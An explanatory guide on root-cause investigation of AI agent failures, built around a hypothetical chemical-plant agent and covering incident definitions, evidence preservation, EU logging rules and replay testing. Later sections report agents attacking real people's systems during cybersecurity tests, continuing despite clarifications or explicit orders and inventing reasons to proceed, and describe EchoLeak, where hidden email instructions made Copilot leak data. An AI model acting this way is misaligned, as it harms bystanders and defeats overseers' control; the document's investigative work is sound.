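# Investigating AI failures in operation: root-cause reviews and the reports filed with insurers and regulators

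## What has to be explained after an AI system fails, and to whom

Businesses and public bodies increasingly let AI systems act on machinery, databases and accounts. When such an action goes wrong, the organisation may have to write two kinds of document. A root-cause review, which software engineers call a post-mortem, is an internal investigation into what the system did, why the failure happened and what must change to prevent another. A filed report is an account of the incident that an insurance policy or a law requires the organisation to send to an insurer or regulator.

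Suppose a chemical plant lets an AI agent adjust reactor settings within limits. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as databases, browsers or, in this case, control software. At 02:10 one night, the agent acts on an outdated maintenance note and raises a reactor's temperature setting. The change ruins a batch worth €180,000, and the line stands idle for 30 hours at €20,000 an hour in lost profit. The stoppage costs €600,000, which brings the total loss to €780,000.

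The plant's managers need to know why the agent did this and whether it will do it again, because they have to decide whether to leave it running. The insurer has a narrower interest in whether the policy covers the loss, and for how much. A regulator will ask whether anyone is at risk, at this plant or at others with the same agent, and whether the companies involved complied with the law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives early warning of harmful patterns as the first purpose of reporting serious incidents.

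The explanations that different parties need overlap. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), told employers that the findings of their own investigation would also give insurers essential information if a claim followed. But an insurer could settle the plant's claim in full using a document that doesn't explain why an old note was still in the system.

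At least two organisations are involved. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It defines a deployer as a body that uses an AI system under its own authority. Here, the company that supplies the agent is the provider, and the plant is the deployer. Often another company trained the underlying model.

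### Which events count as incidents

In law and in the public databases, "incident" has a more exact meaning than the everyday one of any event that went wrong, but definitions differ on whether harm must actually have happened.

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has actually led, directly or indirectly, to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal obligations, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to one of these is an AI hazard. The EU AI Act is narrower still. It defines only a "serious incident", which also requires that harm has occurred. The Act neither defines "incident" on its own nor attaches a reporting duty to it, as the European Commission acknowledges in its draft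 guidance.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI failures, uses a broader definition. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count as an incident any alleged event in which an AI system played a part and which harmed people, property or the environment or came close to doing so (a "near harm"). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) as incidents, but acknowledges that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

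The ruined batch at the plant is harm to property, so the night's events count as an incident under both the OECD's definition and the database's. Whether the harm is "serious" under the AI Act depends on legal thresholds. If a shift operator had spotted the new setting at 02:15 and restored the old one in time to save the batch, the agent would still have made the same decision for the same reasons. But the events would then be a hazard under the OECD's definition and not a serious incident under the AI Act, while the database could still record them as a near harm.

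Even the database usually leaves out events in which the system stops itself, such as a robot detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting down. Atherton and McGregor require an intervention from outside the system, such as a nearby worker cutting the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously. If a check built into the agent had blocked the temperature change, the database would probably have left that event out too.

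Chemical engineers use broader terms than any of these. A glossary from the US National Academies defines "process safety incident" to include unexpected events that only had the potential for serious injury, significant damage or a major interruption of operations. *Near-misses predict future incidents* (2026), a bulletin for plant workers from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives as one example of a near miss the discovery that an operating procedure in use is not the latest version. By that standard, if someone had found the outdated maintenance note a week earlier, the discovery would have been a near miss they could report.

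The narrower definitions leave out events in which all the causes were present but luck, or an alert colleague, prevented the damage. The Health and Safety Executive holds that "pure luck" often separates a near miss from an accident, and that investigating either is equally valuable. It adds that witnesses talk more freely when nobody has been injured or faces a lawsuit. A worker may admit after a near miss that he turned the wrong valve because the valves all look alike, but say after an injury that he has no idea what happened.

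US workplace safety rules for highly hazardous chemicals require employers to investigate events that could reasonably have ended in a catastrophic release as well as those that did, according to *The Importance of Root Cause Analysis During Incident Investigation* by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. For AI, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

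The European Commission defends the narrow focus on serious incidents because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. Sidhu and colleagues accept that a wider duty to report could burden both those who file reports and those who read them. These are reasonable arguments about what to send to an authority, but they have little bearing on what a plant should investigate for itself, since a statutory definition determines who must file and doesn't limit what the plant may review. The danger is that a company will open a review only when the law requires a report.

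### Causes, contributing factors and root causes

Atherton and McGregor, like the European Commission, use a version of the legal but-for test to decide whether an AI system contributed to a harm. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened anyway without the system's action or failure. The plant would have kept its batch without the agent's change at 02:10, so the agent contributed to the loss. By the same test, so did the maintenance note and the decision to let the agent change settings at night, and the test does not rank the three.

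Investigators therefore speak of contributing factors, which are conditions that made the failure possible, more likely or worse, whether or not each would have been enough to cause it alone. The idea is well established in aviation. The international rules for air accident investigation define contributing factors as actions, omissions, events or conditions whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences milder. Naming one does not assign blame. *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), from the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), quotes this definition and argues that investigators should also drop the word "cause" from their final reports because it invites over-simplification.

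OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, still uses the term "root cause" but limits it to "a fundamental, underlying, system-related reason why an incident occurred" that points to failures the employer can correct. In OSHA's example, a worker slips on a puddle of oil. A careless investigator blames the puddle, has it mopped up and tells the worker to be careful. A better one asks where the oil came from and why it stayed on the floor, and may find that the employer has no effective programme for inspecting and repairing equipment, so another leak could happen.

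OSHA warns that there is often more than one root cause. This is a safer guide than the Health and Safety Executive's definition of a root cause as the failing "from which all other causes or failings spring", which suggests a single origin that few accidents have. At the plant, the outdated note is a contributing factor. If the plant has no procedure for withdrawing notes once the work is finished, that may be a root cause. If nobody considered which documents the agent should trust before connecting it to the reactor, that may be another, and the plant could correct both.

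### Why AI failures are harder to investigate than equipment faults

People investigating an AI agent's failure may lack any of the advantages an engineer has with a failed pump. The engineer can usually take the pump apart and find the cracked seal still cracked, the drawings show what the seal was for, and the pump's design does not change during the investigation.

Failures are hard to explain partly because an agent may act differently when it faces the same situation again. The language models inside most current agents calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text and usually pick one partly by chance. Given the same note again, the plant's agent might raise the reactor's temperature nine times in ten or once in fifty, so investigators can learn very little from a single rerun in which it behaves well. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for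 AI Agents*, list what an investigator needs to reconstruct an event: the complete inputs, the exact version of the model and system, and the run-time settings. Those settings include the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of chance picks, and the model's "temperature", which controls how much chance affects each pick and is unrelated to the reactor's temperature.

Another difficulty is that nobody explicitly programmed the behaviour. In a conventional controller, an engineer can look for the line of the program that raised the setting. A model has no line that reads "follow old maintenance notes", because it acquires its behaviour in training, which adjusts an enormous number of internal values. Even the company that trained the model may be unable to say what went wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell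 and colleagues, the company could only hypothesise that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem.

Faults are much easier to find in the written parts of an agent. The following month, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Investigators can also inspect the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, which can show an investigator a false assumption or a misread document. But Ezell and colleagues caution that this visible reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. If the plant's agent wrote at 02:09 that the note called for a higher temperature, investigators have a good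 lead but still have to test it.

The provider may also update the model without any action by the deployer, so the plant may end up testing a later version than the one running that night. If the tests then find no fault, it could be because the fault is rare, because the update removed it, or because the testers failed to recreate the situation. Investigators need a record of versions and changes to tell these explanations apart.

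Finally, the evidence is split between companies. The plant has the maintenance note, the reactor's readings and the night shift's recollections. The provider may hold the agent's reasoning, the system prompt and the history of updates. The two sides may also disagree about who should pay, which makes it harder to exchange documents. Sidhu and colleagues describe warning signs scattered across providers, cloud companies and the businesses that build on their models, with nobody able to see them all.

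Public information was not enough to fully explain EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the filters had let the email through, but not whether the model had classified the hidden instructions as a legitimate request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would have needed internal documents on Copilot's defences and the activity log, the time-stamped record of what the system received, produced and did.

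These differences are matters of degree. Intermittent electrical faults have always been hard to reproduce, and pumps also come from outside suppliers. In one respect an agent is easier to investigate, because it can leave a full written record of everything it read and did, which no night-shift operator does. This helps only if someone kept the record.

### Why "the model was wrong" is not an explanation

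The Health and Safety Executive considers "operator error" rarely acceptable as the sole cause of a failure, because conditions such as poor training or badly designed equipment will have made the error likely. An investigation that finds only that the model was wrong has the same defect. The finding may well be true of a night like the plant's, when the temperature should have stayed where it was, but it leaves out the conditions that made the error likely.

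OSHA gives an example of what can happen when investigations stop at operator error. At a chemical facility, flammable material escapes several times from a relief valve system without catching fire. Each time, the employer investigates and concludes that the operators made mistakes. Then a release ignites and kills several workers. The earlier reviews had missed the budget cuts that left the instruments faulty and the maintenance programme deficient, problems that operators could not have fixed by being more careful.

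"The model was wrong" could mean that any of several different things happened at 02:10. Ezell and colleagues sort an agent's errors by the stage at which they occur: observation, understanding, decision or execution. The plant's agent may have overlooked a newer note in the same file, or read the date without grasping that the instruction had lapsed. It may have noted a doubt in its reasoning and gone ahead when it could have asked a human, or chosen a sensible change and entered the wrong value. It is also possible that the note carried no date and nothing else available to the agent contradicted it, which fits none of these stages. In that case the agent reasoned correctly from bad information, and a more capable model might have done the same.

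The repairs differ accordingly. The plant is responsible for fixing an undated note, while the provider is chiefly responsible for fixing a model that tends to ignore dates, though the plant can require human approval in the meantime. Ezell and colleagues treat the agent's own error as the last in a chain of causes that includes its training and design and the documents, tools and permissions around it. The model's weaknesses can still be contributing factors, but a review that stops at the model's mistake gives the plant no grounds for deciding whether to switch the agent back on.

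## Preserving the evidence before the system is changed

Investigators need records to determine whether a failure came from an overlooked note, a misread date or a wrongly entered value, and some of these records begin to disappear within hours. A restart can erase whatever the agent held in working memory. An automatic update replaces the version that made the decision, and scheduled deletion continues after an incident unless someone stops it.

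### The first hours

At the plant, a sensible order of work would be:

1. Make the process safe. The shift takes manual control of the reactor and withdraws the agent's permission to change settings. If it can do so safely, it pauses the agent but leaves the session open, because closing it may erase part of the record.
2. Stop automatic deletion and updates, including updates that the provider installs remotely. Control systems often thin out older sensor readings to save space, so someone has to switch that off too.
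3. Copy the records, beginning with those that a restart would destroy. Whoever makes the copies notes the time and computes a checksum for each file, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the file. They also compare the clocks of the different systems, since an error of two minutes could make the agent appear to act before it had read the note.
4. Write to the provider. The message identifies the session and asks the provider to keep every record of it, to name the version that was running and to keep that version available. If another company trained the model, the provider should pass the request on.
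5. Only then restart or patch the agent, and write down each change.

If two people are available, one can write to the provider while the other copies files. Preserving evidence does not justify leaving a dangerous setting in place, since a photograph of the screen will record the setting well enough.

Managers will press for a quick restart because each idle hour costs €20,000. But the plant can restart the line without restarting the agent, since operators can run the reactor by hand while the agent stays frozen. A 30-hour stoppage also leaves ample time to copy files. Even if copying delayed the line by an hour, the delay would pay for itself if the records cut the chance of a second €780,000 loss by more than about 2.6 percentage points (20,000 divided by 780,000).

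The choice is harder when people depend on the AI system itself, such as an agent that assigns ambulances to calls. Its operators could copy the whole machine, including its memory, and repair one copy while keeping the other unchanged. They could also go back to an earlier version they trust. If there is no time for either, they should save what a restart would destroy, restore the service and note what they lost.

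### What to keep and what it can prove

Ezell and colleagues link the possible causes of an agent's failure to the records that could confirm them. They sort those records into three groups: activity logs; system documentation and access, meaning how the system is built and configured and the means to run it again; and tool information, meaning the software and accounts through which the agent acts. The checklist below applies these groups to the plant and adds the operators' actions, which fit none of the groups well.

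| Group | Record | What it can prove | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompt | Whether standing instructions told the agent to rely on maintenance notes | Provider |
| Activity logs | Full input context | Whether the agent received a newer note, or a date, along with the old note | Provider; the plant has only the original documents |
| Activity logs | Visible reasoning | Which assumptions or doubts the agent wrote down before acting (a lead to test, not proof of the cause) | Provider, or the company that trained the model |
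| Activity logs | Tool calls and replies | Whether the agent entered the value it had chosen, and how the control software responded | Both |
| System documentation | Model and version | Whether later tests use the same system | Provider |
| System documentation | Sampling settings | How much chance affected the output | Provider |
| System documentation | Recent changes | Whether an update, a new prompt or a new source of documents came before the failure | Each for its own changes |
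| Tool information | Permissions | Whether the agent could act without approval, and who decided that | Plant |
| Tool information | Sensor data | The state of the reactor before, during and after the change | Plant |
| Neither logs nor tools | Operator actions | Whether anyone saw an alarm, approved the change or tried to reverse it | Plant |

An agent consists of more than a model, and Ezell and colleagues want a separate log for each component, including the filters and the code that prepares text for the model. If that code had stripped the date from the maintenance note, the original in the plant's files would still include the date, and only the component's log would show why the model never received it.

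Logs of this kind can still miss the human causes of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors is not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve organisational records, such as approval routes, documented safeguards and registers of the risks that managers accepted. At the plant, these would include the record of the decision to let the agent change settings at night.

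Not all of this belongs in a document that leaves the building. Ezell and colleagues divide the material mainly by how sensitive it is. In the incident report they want:

- redacted activity logs, or the parts that reveal nothing sensitive, such as harmless tool outputs
- the exact model and system version, the sampling settings where these are not sensitive, and links to public documentation
- each tool's name and version, what it let the agent do and reach, its instructions, its access requirements and the data it collects about users

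Web pages change, so the report should link to archived copies from the time of the incident.

Developers and deployers should keep complete logs, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers, available to investigators on request. They should also keep detailed documentation of the system's design, training, evaluation and safeguards, and a log of what changed in each version. For tool use, they should record what the agent tried to do, what the tools returned, any errors, and how the agent obtained access. A severe incident may justify giving investigators access to the model itself, on the company's premises or through a special interface, with the same version and run-time environment as at the time of the incident.

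Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that, without regulation, these recommendations depend on voluntary cooperation. The material withheld from the report matters more to the plant's own review than what the report contains, because an engineer cannot find out what the agent misread without the full input context.

### What the plant loses after 30 days

Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Terms change and differ between products, so the plant has to check its own contract.

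Suppose the agent's provider deletes session logs after 30 days, and the plant spends the first month on repairs and the insurance claim. An engineer who asks for the log on day 35 will get nothing. The plant still has the maintenance note, the sensor readings and a control-system entry showing that the agent's account changed the setting at 02:10. Those records show what the agent did and what happened as a result, but not whether it also received a newer note, whether it wrote down a doubt before going ahead, or which instructions it was following. Investigators could still run the agent on the old note, but they would have to guess at the rest of its input, so the result would be weak evidence about what happened that night.

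A letter on the first day would have prevented this loss, but it would not help with damage that surfaces late, for example if the agent had made a product slightly impure and customers noticed two months later. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation needs more time. They also suggest keeping logs longer from the outset for agents whose mistakes are more likely or could be more severe, which would include an agent controlling a reactor.

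### What EU law will require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end time of each use. Providers of other high-risk systems might therefore comply with logs that omit visible reasoning or sampling settings.

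Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the provision, states that providers must keep logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, also limited to logs under their control. This limit matters when a third company runs the model and holds the record of its reasoning, because the plant and its provider may each be able to say that the record was never under their control.

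Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to investigate without delay after reporting a serious incident. But the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. In its draft guidance, the European Commission interprets "altering" broadly to include software updates, hardware replacements and configuration changes to the components involved, as well as disabling monitoring tools, overwriting training data or modifying log files. The provider can still make an urgent repair if it informs the authorities first.

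The provider has the duty not to alter the system. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, which under the draft means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within a further 24 hours, it counts as unreachable under the draft, and its obligations pass to the deployer.

The 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the logging and retention duties. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 73, so formally that article's incident-reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026. However, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas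 Banka, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting too on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The later dates are probably the better reading in practice, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were also postponed.

The European Union's 2026 amendment moves AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime and calls for equivalent requirements under machinery law by 2 August 2028, including those on keeping logs and reporting incidents. Plant operators who want evidence before then have to arrange for it by contract.

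### Recorders in vehicles and robots

Vehicle regulators decide before any crash what a recorder must store. In the United States, the federal road safety agency's rule *Event Data Recorders* (NHTSA, 2024) extended the recording period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and increased the rate from two readings a second to ten. That raises the number of readings for each measurement from about 10 to about 200. The agency has since given manufacturers a four-year transition that begins on 1 September 2028 (Federal Register, 2026).

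UN News (2026) reports that new international rules require automated vehicles to have a data storage system that records safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight. An April 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require storing images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it.

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, who study robot ethics, proposed something similar for robots in 2017. Their "ethical black box" would work like an aircraft's flight recorder, continuously storing a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident.

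Continuous recording suits the plant's agent better than recording only a short period around a crash. Raising a temperature setting doesn't cause a collision that would trigger a recorder, and staff may not discover the ruined batch until hours after the decision. The recorder would have to save the agent's inputs, version and settings for every action that changes the reactor, even when nothing seems wrong.

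### Privacy limits and contract terms

Complete logs contain information about people. At the plant they may include operators' names, messages and response times, and an office agent's logs could hold customers' correspondence. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the period as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, but the minimum does not entitle a company to keep everything indefinitely. The plant should suspend deletion only for records relevant to the incident and set a date to review the decision.

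A company can keep one complete copy that only a few named people can open, and circulate a redacted one. Replacing names with codes gives limited protection, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that re-identify people in such data. Legal privilege, which lets a company withhold communications with its lawyers from an opponent in court, may cover the lawyers' analysis but generally not the logs.

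The plant can reduce its dependence on the provider by recording everything it sends to the agent and everything that comes back. These records will not include the system prompt, the sampling settings or, where the provider shows customers only a summary, the full reasoning. The plant needs to agree terms with the provider for access to those before anything goes wrong, while it can still choose another supplier.

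The contract should set a retention period long enough for damage that surfaces late, and require the provider to extend it on request. It should also set a deadline for handing over a session's records in a usable format, require advance notice of updates, and keep replaced versions available for testing. The provider will need matching terms from any company whose model it uses. If the provider considers some records too sensitive to release, the contract can let an independent investigator examine them on the provider's premises. The plant also needs permission to pass records to its insurer and to regulators, which an ordinary confidentiality clause might prevent.

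A right of access to the provider's records doesn't help if the provider stores nothing. Before a plant accepts zero data retention for an agent that controls a reactor, it should make sure that its own recorder captures enough to investigate an incident.

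## Testing why the system made its decision

After copying the records, investigators put the events in order, write down each explanation that fits, and work out what each one predicts. Then they replay the situation by running the agent again from the recorded starting point, first unchanged and then with one element altered, and count how often it acts the same way.

### Rebuilding the timeline

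The plant's timeline should begin long before 02:10. It should give the dates of the maintenance note, the end of the maintenance and the provider's last update, along with the minute the agent opened the note, the minute it changed the setting and the time of the first alarm. Each entry should cite the record that supports it, such as a log entry showing that the agent opened the file at 02:07. The timeline should not include "The agent believed the note was current", because that is one of the explanations being tested.

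On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The company said that Claude had apparently believed the targets were part of a simulation, because Claude repeatedly wrote this in its reasoning. By September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic had changed its view. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on Claude's own statements, and attributed the error to wanting to disclose quickly. A plant that must report to its insurer in the first week can avoid the same mistake by sending the timeline without stating a cause.

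### Listing rival explanations

An investigator who starts with a single story will probably test only that one. Ezell and colleagues offer a way to generate several, by sorting causes into three kinds:

- System factors come from the way developers built the agent and are the same wherever it runs. They include training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that passes text and commands between the model and its tools.
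- Contextual factors belong to the particular job: how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information reached it.
- Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes, at any stage from observation to execution.

Some factors could be classed as either system or context, and Ezell and colleagues advise choosing the category that best points to a repair. For example, a note may reach the plant's agent without a date because nobody wrote one, which the plant can fix, or because the scaffolding dropped it, which is the provider's job to fix.

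For the night at the plant, the classification yields at least these explanations:

| Possible explanation | Kind of cause | The agent should raise the setting less often if investigators... |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt tells the agent to rely on maintenance notes | System | delete that instruction and leave the note in place |
| The scaffolding drops the note's date | System | restore the date in the text that reaches the model |
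| A recent update made the model readier to act on what it reads | System | run the previous version |
| The note has no date and nothing contradicts it | Contextual | add a line saying that the maintenance has ended |
| The task description puts output ahead of caution | Contextual | reword the task and leave the note in place |
| A sensor reading was missing | Contextual | supply the reading |
| The agent receives the date but doesn't conclude that the note has lapsed | Cognitive | say outright that the note has lapsed (a more prominent date should do little) |

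Investigators can settle some points from the logs alone, such as whether a date reached the model. They can use replays for the rest, which are most useful when two explanations predict different results. Removing the note entirely is a weak test because almost every explanation that involves the note predicts the same drop.

### Replaying the night unchanged

In the first replays, investigators run the same version of the agent with the same inputs and settings as on the night of the failure, which is why the plant had to preserve all three. They connect the agent to a simulation of the control software so that no command can reach the reactor.

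Suppose the agent raises the setting in 6 of 200 unchanged replays, or 3%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%. If the true rate is 3%, a single rerun has a 97% chance of not showing the failure, and investigators would need 99 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

How much a 3% failure rate matters depends on how often the situation comes up. If the agent faces it 50 times a year, the plant should expect 1.5 failures a year, costing about €1.2 million at €780,000 each. That expected loss is too high to justify putting the agent back in charge of the reactor unchanged.

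If the agent never raised the setting in 200 unchanged replays, investigators would have no reproduced failure on which to test explanations. The failure might be rarer than they thought, or the replay might lack something that mattered, such as a message from the previous shift. They should compare the replay's input with the original log line by line before going further.

Investigators also have to choose where the replay starts. A replay from 02:09, with the note already open, tests only the last decision, because everything the agent did earlier that night stays fixed. A replay from the start of the shift shows how often the agent gets into that position, but it costs more and requires far more simulated data. Anthropic lists the late start as a limitation of its own replays, since a model may misbehave partly because it is continuing something it began earlier in the record.

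A lucky outcome can mislead investigators as easily as an unlucky one. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. This looked like good judgement, but the model kept attacking in most of Anthropic's replays of the run.

### Taking the note away

Now suppose investigators remove the outdated note and run another 200 replays, and the agent never raises the setting. If the note made no difference, the chance that all six raises would fall in the replays with the note is about 1.5%, or 3% if one also counts the opposite result, in which all six fall in the replays without it. This is fairly good evidence that the note was a cause.

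The 200 clean replays are much weaker evidence that the agent is safe without the note. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 200 clean replays is (1 − p)^200, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. A true rate of up to roughly 1.5% is therefore compatible with the result. The "rule of three" gives a quick estimate of this limit. After n trials without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by n.

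At 50 situations a year, a rate of 1.5% would mean 0.75 failures a year, or €585,000 in expected losses. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the plant needs about 3,000 replays without a failure. That would mean at most 0.05 failures a year, or one in 20 years. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%. Even at €1 each, the replays would cost about €3,000, less than ten minutes of lost production.

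| Replays | Raises | Upper 95% limit on the true rate | Failures a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, unchanged | 6 | 6.4% | 3.2 |
| 200, note removed | 0 | 1.5% | 0.75 |
| 3,000, note removed | 0 | 0.1% | 0.05 |

These limits hold only for the replayed situation. The plant's next 50 situations will involve different notes, reactors and batches, and investigators can learn little about them from 3,000 replays of one night. Once they have a likely cause, they should spread the remaining replays over many situations where that cause could have an effect.

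Removing the note also shortens the input and takes away the agent's reason to consider the temperature at all, so a fairer comparison replaces the note with a current one of the same length. Investigators can then put the old note back with an added line saying that the maintenance has ended. If the raises continue at about 3%, the agent is disregarding plain information and the provider needs to fix the agent. If they stop, the plant's undated paperwork is the more likely cause.

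Small differences take many replays to detect. Investigators need roughly 770 replays of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 1%. Testing many changes also makes false findings more likely. If someone tries ten irrelevant changes and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look like a cause. Investigators can reduce this risk by writing down their predictions first and repeating any surprising result with fresh replays.

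Changing one element at a time can also miss causes when either one alone is enough to produce the failure. If two old notes both specified a higher temperature, the agent might still follow one when investigators removed the other, so neither note would appear to be a cause. When no single change makes a difference, the next step is to remove likely causes in pairs.

### How investigators replayed a real incident

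In 2026 investigators used replays on a much more serious failure. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the security team of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a cybersecurity test. Some of the agents under test had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute had run seven models 122 times and found such actions in 10 runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that nine of the ten were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attacked the project of a software developer who had nothing to do with the test.

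The test setup partly explained the model's conduct. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. XenoSpectrum also reports that a configuration error in some of the exercises put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. The institute fixed the security weaknesses and investigated the model's conduct separately because, as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues, test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

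During the attack, the model had written that the developer was a fictional character in the exercise. If this mistake caused the attack, clearer evidence that the developer was real should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that prediction. Agents on long tasks regularly summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary. The institute's researchers took the summary from just before a key step and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either asked the model a direct question or let it continue, with another program simulating its tools' replies. They ran 225 continuations per model, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

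With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. It usually stopped only when the researchers added a section headed with an explicit order not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate of continuing under that order could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

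The baseline differed slightly from the original situation. The model's own summary had used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, and the researchers replaced these with neutral wording in every version. The result therefore shows that the attack didn't depend on those words at that point, but not how much they had contributed earlier.

In September Anthropic had published similar experiments on the incidents it disclosed in July, one of which also involved Mythos 5. Its researchers added signs that the internet connection was real just before the model committed to a harmful plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When the researchers added one unambiguous line stating that the host was on the public internet, the share in which the model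 followed the original plan fell to 0%, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Both investigations found that the model's stated view of the situation could change a great deal while its actions barely changed, and that blunt statements worked where hints failed. These findings are more credible because the investigations examined separate incidents and used somewhat different methods.

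Anthropic also tested how the position of an instruction affects whether the model follows it. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, in 55% when one step of the model's own work came after it, and in 40% when three steps did. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Any repair that consists of a new instruction could weaken in the same way. If the plant adds "ignore notes for completed work" to the agent's standing instructions, it should test the rule after several simulated hours of routine adjustments, because a test at the start of a session could make the rule look much more effective than it is.

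Similar incidents can also have different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company, but it recognised that the company was real and assumed it was a permitted target. When Anthropic's researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. The correction that worked for one model would have done little for the other.

Neither organisation could trace the behaviour to a definite cause in training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supports that reasoning, but they had no access to the details of training. Anthropic had that access and still found no single root cause. Replays can show which inputs an action depends on, but they reveal much less about why a model responds to those inputs as it does. The institute's researchers also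 caution that they studied only cybersecurity exercises, so their percentages can't be applied to a chemical plant.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Investigators usually have two accounts of why the agent acted as it did: the reasoning it wrote before acting and the answers it gives to questions afterwards. Both come from the system under investigation, and the 2026 experiments found serious faults in each.

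Anthropic took the tool responses that Mythos 5 had received during one incident and showed them to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the surrounding record. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion at about 1% of its steps. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly but almost never did so while working on the task.

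The reasons Mythos 5 gave were often bad. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 invalid arguments that models offered when asked whether the developer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the developer's project as a sign that the target was staged, though many real programmers use such assistants. In 12% of answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the surroundings were artificial. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Less capable Anthropic models made such arguments less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. The researchers think the errors reflect a form of "motivated reasoning".

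Written reasoning can also leave out the important point. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

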